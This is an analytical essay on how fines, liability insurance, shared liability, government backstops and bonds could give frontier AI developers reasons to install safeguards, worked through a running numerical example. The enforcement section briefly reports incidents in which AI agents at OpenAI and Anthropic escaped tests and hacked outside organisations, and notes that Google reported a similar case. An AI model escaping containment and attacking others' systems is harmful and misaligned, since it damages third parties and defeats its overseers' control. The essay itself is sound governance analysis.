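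Fines work better alongside damages. If courts would make the larger developer pay everything it could after an accident, the safeguards would save it $20 million a year in damages. Fines would then need to provide only the other $10 million of incentive, and they would do so if the Commission punished one breach in thirty. The start-up is harder to influence. If it had $500 million in reachable assets, the safeguards would save it $5 million a year in damages, and it would still have a reason to refuse them even if it were sure to be fined.

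### Enforcement since August 2026

Nobody knows yet how often the Commission will punish breaches. Its AI Office gained the power to fine model providers on 2 August 2026, a year after the providers' duties began. Models released before August 2025 have until 2027 to comply (Agence Europe, *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

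The first fines could come from incidents in which AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from tests and hacked other organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission might open formal investigations in December or January. By 24 November, both companies had answered two rounds of questions, including how many incidents there had been and how many affected the EU, according to *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家* (黃, 2026). As of 6 December, the Commission had not found either company in breach or imposed any fine.

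Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, says the Act clearly doesn't apply to testing. An unnamed Commission official replied that it can apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, and that Hugging Face, which was hacked, has customers there. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission might also treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment. If Scannell is right, there is no chance of a fine for some of the most dangerous conduct, because companies test their most capable models internally before releasing them. Google has reported a similar incident, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

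The European Commission's general approach may also keep fines rare. The Commission calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" and may use its formal powers if those discussions are not enough. Discussions are quick and may persuade a developer to fix a problem that would take years to litigate. But a developer that expects a warning before any fine can save $30 million a year by waiting for one.

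Other measures should make breaches easier to find. The AI Office has opened a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build products on someone else's model. Whistleblowers may be especially useful, since a developer's engineers know whether it has installed a safeguard. The office also added an enforcement team of 38 people around the time its powers took effect. That team is small if it must check the inner workings of many models.

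So far, the office's best-known cases concern incidents the developers disclosed themselves. Large fines, like lawsuits, could therefore discourage them from reporting problems. The Commission can reduce this risk by fining a developer less when it reports a problem promptly and more when it hides one. The maximum fine for a misleading answer is the same as for breaking the safety rules, so the Commission could punish concealment severely.

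### Fixed caps in American states

California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most advanced models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53 bases penalties on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation. Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025) says these penalties apply to a large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, does not report an incident or departs from its own safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

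These fines are too small to make the developer pay for the safeguards in the running example. Even if California caught every violation, it would have to count thirty in a year to give the developer a financial reason to spend $30 million on safeguards, and New York would have to count eleven. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) points out that California's $1 million limit applies even to incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. That maximum penalty would be a ten-thousandth of the loss from the $10 billion accident.

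An earlier version of SB 53 had a maximum penalty of $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. At that level, three violations a year would be enough. The lower cap makes more sense for a law that mainly requires companies to publish and report. Schwarcz and Wolff support this emphasis because incident reports would help governments and insurers learn which safeguards work. A small penalty may be enough to make a company file a report that costs little to write, but is unlikely to be enough if the report would expose it to a large lawsuit.

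SB 53 can also penalise a developer for not following its own framework. If the framework commits it to the safeguards, the developer could owe $1 million for leaving them out. To avoid this, a developer could write a vaguer framework, though customers and courts might then trust it less.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, would require companies to report incidents and be able to shut down their models, with penalties of up to $20 million a day, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). A thirty-day violation could cost $600 million, twice the EU maximum for the developer in the running example. But the bill would apply only to companies with at least $500 million a year in AI revenue, so a smaller company with an equally dangerous model would owe nothing.

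### When revenue is a good measure of harm

Revenue is a reasonable stand-in for harm when a model has many users and each use carries a small risk. Suppose chatbots cause $2 of harm to outsiders for every $100 of sales. A developer with $10 billion in revenue causes $200 million of harm, and one with $500 million causes $10 million. A fine of 3% of revenue is one and a half times the harm in each case. If the regulator punishes two breaches in three, both developers pay the full cost of the harm on average. This has the same effect as Polinsky and Shavell's multiplier for damages, and the regulator doesn't have to measure the harm separately for each company.

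Revenue is a poor measure of catastrophic risk, which depends more on what a model can do and who can use it. A developer that releases a powerful model for anyone to download may earn nothing from the people who run it. A model that a company uses only for its own research has no customers, but it can still escape and attack someone else's computers. An early-stage company may spend billions of dollars training a powerful model before it sells anything.

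The cost of training might be a better basis for fining such companies. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set penalties of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. If the start-up with $500 million in revenue used $1 billion of computing power to train its model, a first penalty could reach $100 million. The safeguards would then be worth buying if the state punished at least 30% of breaches.

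Computing cost would become a poorer guide to danger as small models became more capable. A minimum fine would reduce this problem. The EU's alternative maximum of €15 million serves this purpose, but it would need to be several times higher to influence the start-up.

### What antitrust fines show

Economists have studied revenue-based fines most closely in competition law, where authorities use them against cartels, groups of companies that agree to keep prices high. Bageri, Katsoulacos and Spagnolo, in *The Distortive Effects of Antitrust Fines Based on Revenue* (2013), find that such fines can raise a cartel's prices. At the most profitable price, a small increase costs the cartel almost no profit, but it reduces sales and revenue, and therefore the expected fine. A cartel that the fine does not deter will therefore charge more than it would without any fine.

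The same effect would probably do less damage in AI. A cartel does harm mainly through high prices, whereas a higher price for a risky model reduces its use, which may protect outsiders. The effect would also be small, because with a fine of 3% of revenue and a 10% chance of punishment, an extra dollar of revenue adds only 0.3 cents to the expected fine.

The economists' second finding is that a revenue-based fine is large compared with what a company with a low profit margin gained from the cartel. A company that buys expensive inputs and resells them, for example, has a lot of revenue but keeps little of it. An AI developer's gain from leaving out safeguards is the $30 million it saves, whatever its margin, but its margin still affects whether it can pay the fine. A fine of $300 million would take a tenth of a $3 billion annual profit, but it could bankrupt a developer that was losing money.

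Their third finding is more serious for AI. Caps on fines based on a company's total sales treat diversified companies differently from specialised ones. Two developers might have identical models and $10 billion each in AI revenue, while one also sells $390 billion of phones and advertising. If all its sales counted, the diversified developer would face a maximum fine of $12 billion, and the safeguards would be worth buying even if the regulator punished only one breach in 400. For the specialist, the regulator would have to punish one breach in ten. Nothing about the models justifies that difference, although the Commission could correct it by fining the diversified company a smaller percentage.

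### How data-protection fines were set and collected

Data-protection law is a closer precedent for AI. Since 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has allowed fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue. Some prominent cases suggest that a company can end up paying far less than the fine a regulator announces.

In 2019, Britain's data regulator said it intended to fine British Airways £183 million after hackers stole customers' details. It reduced the fine to £20 million in 2020 after considering the airline's objections and the effects of the pandemic. If the Commission's fines shrank by the same proportion, a $300 million fine would become about $33 million. That fine would deter the developer in the running example only if it expected to be punished for about nine breaches in ten.

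A German case shows why courts may resist calculations based on revenue. The telecoms company 1&1 gave a customer's phone number to a caller who had provided only the customer's name and date of birth. The federal data regulator fined it €9.55 million, using guidelines that started from a company's revenue. In 2020, a court in Bonn cut the fine to €900,000. It objected that basing fines mainly on revenue would punish large companies too harshly for minor breaches and small companies too lightly for serious ones. A start-up with little revenue and a dangerous model could likewise be fined too lightly.

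Appeals also delay payment. Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States. Meta appealed, and under Irish law the regulator can't collect a fine until the courts have dealt with the appeal. Delay makes a fine less of a deterrent unless the company has to pay interest. To a developer that discounts future costs at 10% a year, $300 million due in five years is worth $186 million today, so the necessary punishment rate rises from 10% to 16%.

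Delay may be less of a problem under the AI Act, because an appeal to the EU's courts does not automatically suspend a Commission fine. The Commission often accepts a bank guarantee while a case continues, which also protects the Commission if the company later runs out of money. Three well-known cases can't show how fines usually turn out, but they are a good reason not to assume that developers will expect to pay the legal maximum.

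### Fines compared with a tax on risk

A government could instead tax developers on the expected harm from their models. In the running example, the tax would be $200 million a year without the safeguards and $100 million with them. The safeguards would cut any developer's tax by $100 million a year, so the start-up would have as much reason to install them as the company with $10 billion in revenue. A developer would pay every year, before any accident, and the government would not need to catch it breaking a rule.

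Like strict liability for a rich developer, the tax would lead a developer to withdraw a model that did more harm than good. Fines would not have this effect, because a developer that complies with every rule pays nothing for the harm its model still causes.

The tax is difficult to set because the regulator must estimate how likely a catastrophe is and how much each precaution reduces that chance. To enforce a rule, it only has to establish whether a developer installed the required safeguards. The estimate doesn't have to be exact, though. The developer would install the safeguards as long as they cut its tax bill by at least $30 million, so the regulator could underestimate their benefit by up to 70%. But if it charged every large training run the same amount, installing the safeguards wouldn't reduce the developer's tax at all.

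A regulator that couldn't measure risk might base the tax on revenue. Schwarcz and Wolff describe a similar practice among cyber insurers, which couldn't easily tell how well a customer protected its computers and so set premiums mostly by the customer's revenue or industry. Customers that invested in better security often got no discount, so they had little financial reason to invest.

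## Requiring liability insurance

Under compulsory liability insurance, developers would also pay for risk every year, but private insurers would set the amount instead of a government. The developer pays a premium, and if its model causes an accident, the insurer pays the victims up to a limit. Victims can then collect more than the developer owns, and the developer pays for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens.

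Car insurance is a familiar example of compulsory liability insurance. Massachusetts required it in 1927, and every other American state except New Hampshire eventually followed, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a think-tank report that Fathom sponsored.

### How a mandate works

A mandate has to specify which developers must carry insurance, how much, against which harms, and from which insurers. A developer would then have to prove that it is insured, perhaps by filing its policy with a regulator before training or releasing a large model. The regulator would need the power to stop an uninsured developer from going ahead, because a fine might be cheaper than the premium.

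American nuclear law lets a plant operator prove that it can pay for damage through private insurance, another company's indemnity, its own funds or a combination, on terms that the regulator sets (text on OpenJurist). If an AI law were as flexible, the richest developers could avoid outside insurers entirely.

Suppose the developer in the running example must carry $5 billion of cover, and the law limits its liability to that amount, so victims can't collect from its own $2 billion. The insurer expects to pay $100 million a year in claims without the safeguards and $50 million with them. If the premium depends on the developer's own risk, the safeguards save the developer $50 million a year and cost $30 million, so it installs them. If the premium is flat, the developer saves nothing by installing them.

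Without the limit on liability, victims could take the developer's $2 billion as well, because the loss is larger than the policy. The safeguards would then save the developer another $20 million a year, regardless of its premium. The developer would install them if its premium fell by just $10 million, a fifth of the true reduction in expected claims, so even an insurer that judged risk quite badly could cut the premium by enough.

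An insurance mandate still depends on liability, because an insurer pays only what its customer legally owes. The guesthouse owner who has no claim against the developer can't collect from its insurer. If victims of the $10 billion accident could prove their case only half the time, the insurer would expect to pay half as much, and the safeguards would cut the premium by only $25 million. Because its own assets are out of reach, the developer would then leave out the safeguards.

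Insurers may also refuse to pay when a developer has been grossly negligent or has broken the policy's safety conditions. This gives the developer a reason to be careful, but it means victims can collect only from the developer's own assets. A legislature could require the insurer to pay victims first and recover the money from the developer afterwards.

The alternative is to require developers to hold enough assets to pay for the harm they cause. The developer in the running example installs the safeguards once it has $3 billion to lose, and nobody has to assess its risk. But a young company might struggle to raise another $1 billion and keep it within victims' reach. Economic theory doesn't clearly favour either rule. Trout notes that asset requirements may work better when a company can mainly reduce the chance of an accident, and insurance when it can mainly reduce how much harm an accident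 does.

### Moral hazard and what insurers do about it

Insurance can make a company less careful because someone else pays for the loss, a problem known as moral hazard. Suppose the developer's model could also cause a $1 billion accident, and a $5 million precaution would cut the yearly chance by one percentage point. An uninsured developer would take the precaution because it would save $10 million in expected damages. With $5 billion of cover at a flat premium, the developer would save nothing by taking the precaution, so it wouldn't take it.

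In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh moral hazard. An insurer can charge riskier customers more, require deductibles, inspect customers, and refuse to cover those that lack basic protections. It can also fund safety research or lobby for stricter regulation. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI agents and could gain from a mandate. Trout completed the research before joining, and the company did not fund it.

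The framework starts with the incentives a company has before it buys insurance. If those incentives are already good, insurance can only weaken them. If something distorts them, such as a shortage of assets or a race against competitors, an insurer might improve them, depending on the kind of risk, the policyholder, the insurer and how hard insurers compete.

Studies of pollution insurance fit this account. Trout cites research finding that insurance for small, frequent pollution at best helped a little and sometimes made companies less careful, while insurance for rare disasters, such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, reduced harm on balance. An insurer that could lose a large sum in one accident has more reason to inspect a customer than one that expects many small claims.

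Specialised insurers have done particularly well, and so have mutuals, which are insurers owned by their policyholders. One specialist, American Nuclear Insurers, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and bases premiums partly on the results. It also has a monopoly on some compulsory cover. This matters because an insurer in a competitive market may spend money making a customer safer and then lose that customer to a cheaper rival.

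Under a negligence rule, a monopoly insurer could keep claims down by keeping standards low across the industry, because courts often judge a company by comparing it with others in its industry. This wouldn't work under strict liability, where a company is liable regardless of how careful it was. Trout therefore thinks insurance works better with strict liability than with negligence.

### Trout's narrow mandate

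Trout earlier treated developers' limited assets as the main reason to require insurance, and was surprised to conclude that they are not the biggest problem. The largest companies could pay for any accident that insurers could cover. OpenAI and Anthropic might be able to raise the money from investors, unless the accident scared them away. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents.

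Other distortions seem more important to Trout. Developers are racing for a market they expect to be enormous, and they share the benefits of safety research with competitors. One company's accident could ruin the whole industry's reputation. Founders of young companies also tend to underestimate rare dangers, and the developer most willing to race ahead may be the one that underestimates them most.

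An outside insurer can correct that last mistake even when the developer is rich. Suppose a developer that could pay the full $10 billion believes its risk is 0.2% a year, a tenth of the true figure. It values the safeguards at only $10 million, so it doesn't install them. An insurer that estimated the risk correctly would take $50 million off the premium for $5 billion of cover in return for the safeguards, and the developer would then install them even if it still believed its own estimate.

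Trout warns against requiring many companies to buy perhaps $100 million of cover. Insurers would compete for the business, exclude the worst catastrophes if the law let them, and wait for claims before studying the risk closely. In the running example, the safeguards would cut even a perfectly accurate premium for $100 million of cover by only $1 million a year.

The mandate Trout prefers would require a few leading developers to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for a short list of catastrophic harms. Insurers usually exclude failures of critical infrastructure and attacks with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, but the mandate wouldn't allow those exclusions. With $2 billion of cover and its own $2 billion still at stake, the developer in the running example would save $40 million a year by installing the safeguards, if its premium reflected its risk.

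The difficulty is finding an insurer. After talking to people in the industry, Trout expects a few companies to offer up to a few hundred million dollars of cover, for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the limit. The market would probably fail much above $500 million. Trout would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, which would return any surplus to its members and could borrow their engineers. If developers didn't form one, the government could force insurers to share the risk through a joint underwriting association, probably at higher premiums.

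A mutual run by the companies it insures might be too lenient with them. Trout (2026) replies in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that no single policyholder would control the board. That helps against one reckless member, but it helps less if all the leading developers want low premiums. Trout also proposes requiring the mutual to keep a high financial-strength rating, which would give it a reason to resist that pressure.

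### Why Trout would bar captives

A developer could also meet a mandate by insuring itself through a pure captive, an insurer wholly owned by the company it insures. Microsoft, Meta and Google already use captives for some risks, and CSIS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have explored them.

Trout would not let developers satisfy the mandate with captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they cover. A captive depends on its parent and is unlikely to challenge the parent's view of its own risk. It has no reason to fund research that helps competitors or to protect the industry's reputation. If the largest developers all insured themselves, smaller ones might also be unable to get coverage.

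How much a captive insurer adds to its parent's financial incentive depends on how much capital it holds. If it held $5 billion of its own, the parent would install the safeguards to protect that money. If it sold the parent a $5 billion policy but held only $500 million, the safeguards would be worth only another $5 million a year to the parent. A captive can therefore address a developer's shortage of assets if a regulator makes it hold enough capital, but it does little about overconfidence or the race between developers.

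### Weil's plan to replace certifiers with insurers

Weil proposed in July 2026 that insurers should do the job of private certifiers, to avoid the certifiers' conflict of interest. The model is electrical testing. Fire insurers backed Underwriters Laboratories when it began in 1894 because they needed honest tests, since they paid when faulty wiring burned down a building.

Under Weil's proposal, developers would have to carry liability insurance but would get no immunity in return. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent, but it wouldn't have to decide which models were safe. An insurer would examine a developer's tests, what its models can do and how people could use them, perhaps with help from an independent evaluator. It could then make cover conditional on particular fixes.

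Policies would run for a year and cover the developer's whole business. The insurer would conduct a new review if the developer began a new frontier training run, decided to let anyone download a model, or had a model with abilities beyond those the insurer had assessed. A developer whose models were hard to evaluate would pay more, which would give it a reason to let outsiders examine them. Weil suggests that Congress could add the insurance requirement by amending the FRONTIER Act.

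Developers would choose and pay their insurers, just as they would certifiers. Unlike a lenient certifier, a lenient insurer eventually has to pay for its mistakes. This should work well for harms that happen every year, but a rare catastrophe gives an insurer much less feedback. An insurer that charged far too little could, like a lenient certifier, go a decade or more without an accident. Meanwhile, it might look like the most successful insurer in the market, and the employee who set the price might leave.

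An insurer can also run out of money. If it sold a $5 billion policy but could pay only $1 billion, it would have as little reason as a judgment-proof developer to worry about losses above $1 billion. Weil accepts that for the most extreme risks, an insurer would have no more at stake than a paid auditor. The proposal would therefore require insurers to publish their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep some direct public oversight.

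Weil expects many precautions to reduce both insurable and uninsurable harm. Stronger containment during tests, for instance, could prevent both an ordinary computer break-in and a far worse escape. That seems right for containment, but an insurer would have no financial reason to require a precaution that helped only in disasters beyond its policy limit.

### What happened with cyber insurance

The record of cyber insurance, which covers another fast-changing digital risk, is much less encouraging than Weil's history of fire insurance. Schwarcz and Wolff find that cyber insurers did little to reduce their customers' exposure to attacks.

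Cyber insurers lacked data on past attacks because companies rarely had to report them, except for breaches of personal information, and many kept quiet to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. Attackers also changed their methods, so past claims were a poor guide to future ones. An unexpected surge of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 led insurers to double or triple many customers' premiums.

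Insurers mostly assessed customers with long questionnaires, in which a company could say that it encrypted its data without revealing whether it had done so properly. More intrusive checks risked driving the customer to a competitor. Premiums therefore depended little on how well a customer protected itself.

Cyber insurers also didn't know which protections worked best. The lawyers they supplied after an attack sometimes discouraged investigators from recording what had gone wrong, in case a claimant used the record in court. This may have reduced the customer's liability, but it made the next attack harder to prevent. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to repeat the pattern by requiring precautions that look good in a lawsuit but do little for safety. They think insurers would do better with risks such as self-driving car crashes, which are visible and frequent enough to produce good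 data.

Trout replies that cyber insurers have recently improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and agree on some requirements, such as two-factor authentication. AI insurers could similarly attack a customer's model in controlled tests instead of waiting for real losses. Nuclear insurers had hardly any accident data in the 1970s, yet they estimated one serious incident every 400 reactor-years, which turned out to be roughly right. The latest government report at the time had estimated one every 20,000 reactor-years.

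The nuclear record is encouraging, but reactors change slowly, while a frontier developer may release several new models in a year. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on AI agents, acknowledges that conventional insurance models based on past claims will always lag behind, and recommends basing premiums partly on performance tests.

Trout's other answer is that even a crude premium can discourage risky activity. A flat premium can stop some models that shouldn't run, but it gives developers no reason to make the others safer. If the law required $5 billion of cover and the insurer charged all similar developers $100 million, the developer whose model earned $80 million a year would shut it down, which is the right result. But if the model earned $150 million, the developer would keep running it without the safeguards, since they wouldn't lower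 its premium. Society would then lose $50 million a year, when it could have gained $20 million with the safeguards.

Both sides favor compulsory incident reporting. Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to require it because cyber insurers failed to collect good data themselves for more than twenty years, and Trout thinks it would make bad security harder to hide. On the evidence so far, an insurance mandate without compulsory reporting would probably leave insurers short of good data, as they were in the early years of cyber insurance.

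### What insurers sell now

Until recently, most business policies didn't mention AI, so it was unclear whether they covered accidents caused by a model. Trout and colleagues think that such policies contain the vast majority of insurers' exposure to AI agents and that insurers haven't priced it. Insurers are now limiting that exposure. In January 2026, a standard exclusion for generative AI took effect in the wording that many American insurers use for general liability policies.

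More than 60 American insurers have filed to use AI exclusions, and state regulators have approved over 80% of the requests, according to CSIS. Some insurers, including AIG by its own account, are securing the option but not using it yet. W.R. Berkley's especially broad exclusion removes cover for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a claimant's allegation that AI was used could leave the defendant uninsured for that claim. In July, the company that publishes the standard policy wording confirmed that it was drafting further exclusions for AI agents.

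A small market offers explicit cover:

- Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018 and pays when a model falls below an agreed standard.
- Armilla covers poor performance, false output and breaches of regulations, up to $25 million per customer.
- AIUC covers AI agents for up to $50 million and requires certification against its own safety standard, with tests every quarter.
- Testudo began selling cover for lawsuits over generative AI in January 2026.
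- CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its products in June 2026.

Leading developers can buy somewhat more. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. A $5 billion mandate would require about seventeen times as much. In the running example, even a perfectly priced $300 million policy would add only $3 million a year to the value of the safeguards.

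Insurers have a good economic reason to be cautious. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists conditions for insuring a risk, including that losses happen by chance, that the largest loss is limited, and that both sides can accept the premium. Insurers also rely on most customers not having accidents at the same time. But by Trout and colleagues' count, three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could produce thousands of claims at once.

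The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think these worries will prove exaggerated, because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a dedicated market will grow, as one did for cyber risks. Trout and colleagues think cover in the billions is possible by 2030 if insurers share incident data and agree on standards. Until then, requiring a large amount of cover could amount to a ban on frontier development. To avoid this, a legislature could start by requiring only as much as insurers can supply and raise the amount on a published timetable, although the early requirement would do little about catastrophes.

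A high insurance minimum would be hardest on small companies. At Trout's estimated prices, $5 billion of cover would cost $300 million to $500 million a year, assuming an insurer would sell it. A developer with $10 billion in revenue could pay that, but a start-up with $500 million would have to spend most or all of its revenue. Trout suggests letting small developers carry less cover, but a small developer's model can be just as dangerous as a large developer's.

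### The nuclear industry's layers

Congress faced a similar shortage of insurance when companies wanted to build nuclear power stations. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what operators owe after an accident and divides the cost into layers. These are the current figures in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*:

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
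| Private policy | The insurer of the site where the accident happens | $500 million |
| Shared assessment | The owners of all 95 covered reactors | Up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total |
| Surcharge | The same owners | Up to about $7.9 million more per reactor |
| Anything further | Congress decides whether to provide relief | No fixed amount |

Owners pay the shared assessment only after an accident. It falls equally on every reactor above a minimum size, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Many European countries also use layers of coverage. Under the Paris Convention, private insurance provides at least €700 million, the national government €500 million and a group of governments €300 million, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026).

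The American scheme compensated people quickly after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes, and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. They had $140 million available, so the accident didn't test the shared layer.

Equal shares do little to reward care. After a $10 billion accident, the policy would pay $500 million and the owners would pay $100 million per reactor, however well or badly they ran their plants. Nuclear operators have another strong reason to be careful, because a serious accident can destroy their own reactor. An AI developer could cause a disaster on other people's computers without losing its model or data centres.

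### Adapting the scheme to AI

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes making developers of frontier models strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences" and requiring them to carry insurance for these events, which cause a catastrophe or easily could have. Nobody else in the supply chain would be liable, so insurers wouldn't need to set money aside for several policyholders facing claims over the same event. The law would also cap the developer's liability to keep premiums affordable.

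A liability cap can weaken a developer's incentive to take care, though bankruptcy already limits what a developer can lose. Trout would set the cap well above what developers could pay. For the developer in the running example, a $5 billion cap with a matching policy and a risk-based premium raises the value of the safeguards from $20 million to $50 million a year. For a developer that could pay the full $10 billion, the same cap lowers that value from $100 million to $50 million. That developer would still install the $30 million safeguards, but would turn down a $70 million precaution with the same effect. Trout suggests that a cap far above $200 billion would add little care, and a cap near $200 billion would avoid this problem for all but the largest disasters.

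One drawback of making the developer exclusively liable is that a deployer that gave a dangerous model access to a power grid would owe victims nothing, unless its contract with the developer or another law made it pay.

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) borrows the idea of a shared layer. If one developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers would cover the rest, in shares based on how risky each company was. Friedman hopes this would lead competitors to monitor one another, agree on safety practices and share tools for controlling models. They might need an exemption from competition law to make such agreements.

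The table shows how these schemes would change incentives in the running example if there were ten developers. It assumes that shares are equal, premiums are based on risk, and the other nine developers can all pay.

| Who pays for the $10 billion accident | What the safeguards save the developer each year | What they save each other developer |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, up to its $2 billion | $20 million | Nothing |
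| A $500 million policy, then all ten developers equally | $14.5 million | $9.5 million |
| The developer's $2 billion, then the other nine | $20 million | $8.9 million |
| The developer's first $500 million, then the other nine | $5 million | $10.6 million |
| A $500 million policy, then the government at no charge | $5 million | Nothing |

Every sharing scheme would compensate the victims in full, but none would be enough by itself to make the developer spend $30 million. The nuclear-style scheme would make the developer slightly less careful than ordinary liability does, because its competitors would pay most of the damages.

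Friedman prefers to guard against moral hazard by making the developer spend everything it has before the others pay. The developer's own incentive then stays at $20 million, and competitors have a reason to supply the missing $10 million. If two of them each contributed a little over $5 million a year towards the safeguards, all three companies would be better off. But each competitor would rather let the others pay, and the developer might not want rivals inspecting its models closely enough to know which safeguards it needed.

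Friedman also considers making the others pay earlier, because bankruptcy might destroy a company that was close to a safety breakthrough or let someone worse acquire its technology. Earlier payment would sharply reduce the developer's own incentive, as the $500 million case in the table shows. To limit this effect, Friedman suggests treating the others' payments as loans that the developer must repay.

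Risk-based shares would help more if they rewarded precautions. Friedman suggests measuring risk by computing power, model size and AI revenue. Installing safeguards would change none of these, so it wouldn't reduce a developer's share of the cost of someone else's accident.

### Government backstops

A government could cover losses above the limits of private cover. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare such a backstop but adopt it in stages, with insurers and developers paying first. CSIS describes a sketch by Trout and colleagues in which about $500 million of private insurance and an industry fund in the low tens of billions of dollars would pay before the government did. Investors might also cover some losses through catastrophe bonds.

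The usual precedent is terrorism insurance. After insurers lost $32.5 billion in the attacks of 11 September 2001, many withdrew or restricted terrorism cover, and building projects stalled because lenders required it. In response, Congress agreed in 2002 to share insurers' future losses from terrorism. CSIS reports that Trout and colleagues warn this arrangement has worked partly as a subsidy and made insured companies less careful.

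The table's last row shows how a free backstop could do the same to AI. If taxpayers pay for everything above $500 million, neither the insurer nor the developer has a reason to care about the larger loss. Refusing to create a backstop might not solve this, because companies know that governments find it hard to abandon victims or an important industry after a disaster.

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout therefore proposes that the government charge for its protection through the survey-based fee on large training runs. To encourage honest answers, the government would pay experts more when their answers proved more common than the group had predicted. It could ignore a developer's own answer when setting that developer's fee. Nuclear operators also used to pay fees for government cover, but the fees depended on each plant's power output, so careful operators paid as much as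 careless ones whose plants had the same output.

The fees would help pay for shared safety research. The government would add to developers' contributions, giving more when more developers supported a project. Under the usual formula for this kind of matching, if four developers each gave about $9.4 million, the government would bring the total to $150 million, enough to pay for the research programme in the first section, which no developer would fund alone.

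Any backstop also needs a clear trigger. A nuclear accident can be traced to one reactor, but a faulty model could harm thousands of businesses in different places, and they might disagree about whether they had suffered one catastrophe or many unrelated accidents. CSIS recommends that the law name the official who decides whether the backstop applies, the kinds of failure that count and the minimum loss. Unclear wording can lead to long disputes. After a cyberattack in 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to a loss of about $1.4 billion, and they didn't settle until January 2024.

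## Requiring bonds

Insurers would probably cover a leading developer for only a few hundred million dollars, and a government backstop could leave taxpayers to pay the rest. A bond instead commits money before any accident. "Bond" can refer to three very different arrangements, each putting different people's money at risk.

| Type | How it works | Who loses money after an accident | Who has a reason to watch the developer |
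|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bond | The developer deposits money with the government | The developer's owners | The regulator, but no outside company |
| Surety bond | Another company, the surety, promises to pay and can then recover the money from the developer | The developer, and the surety if the developer can't repay it | The surety, mainly to check that the developer could repay |
| Catastrophe bond | Investors put up money that goes to victims if a defined disaster happens | The investors | The investors, when they decide what return to demand |

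Cash bonds and surety bonds can both serve as assurance bonds. A developer may also forfeit an assurance bond for breaking a safety duty, even if no accident follows.

### Depositing cash

Suppose the developer in the running example must deposit $3 billion and would lose only that deposit if an accident occurred. The developer would exactly break even by installing the safeguards, so any larger deposit would make it install them.

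At least $1 billion of the deposit would have to be new money from investors, because the developer has only $2 billion in reachable assets. Moving those assets into a government account would stop the developer from spending them before victims could claim them, but it would not make the developer more careful, since the developer already stood to lose them.

A deposit is also expensive. If the developer could earn 6% a year on the $3 billion elsewhere, the bond costs it $180 million a year, while the safeguards prevent only $100 million of harm. A small company that pays 10% for its capital would lose $300 million a year.

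Not all of this is a loss to society, because the deposit can earn interest. The Railroad Commission of Texas, which regulates the state's oil industry, sends the interest on producers' cash deposits to a clean-up fund. If a regulator paid the developer 4% interest instead, the deposit would cost the developer $60 million a year. The deposit and safeguards together would then cost $90 million, slightly less than the harm they prevent.

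The developer bears the cost of the deposit whether or not it installs the safeguards, so a high cost can make it withdraw a model that is worth running. For example, a model might earn $200 million a year and, with the safeguards, cost society $130 million. If the deposit earned no interest, the developer would pay $180 million for the bond and $30 million for the safeguards, and would expect to forfeit another $30 million, so it would lose $40 million a year by running the model.

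A cash bond has one clear advantage over a fine, which is that the regulator already holds the money. If the company appealed, the company rather than the regulator would have to wait for it.

### Refunding the deposit as the danger shrinks

The ecological economists Costanza and Perrings proposed a more flexible version in *A Flexible Assurance Bonding System for Improved Environmental Management* (1990). A company starting an activity with uncertain effects would deposit a sum equal to the best current estimate of the worst damage it might do. The government would return the money, with interest, as the company showed that the damage would be smaller than feared or not happen. The company would therefore pay for the uncertainty and have a reason to fund research that reduced it.

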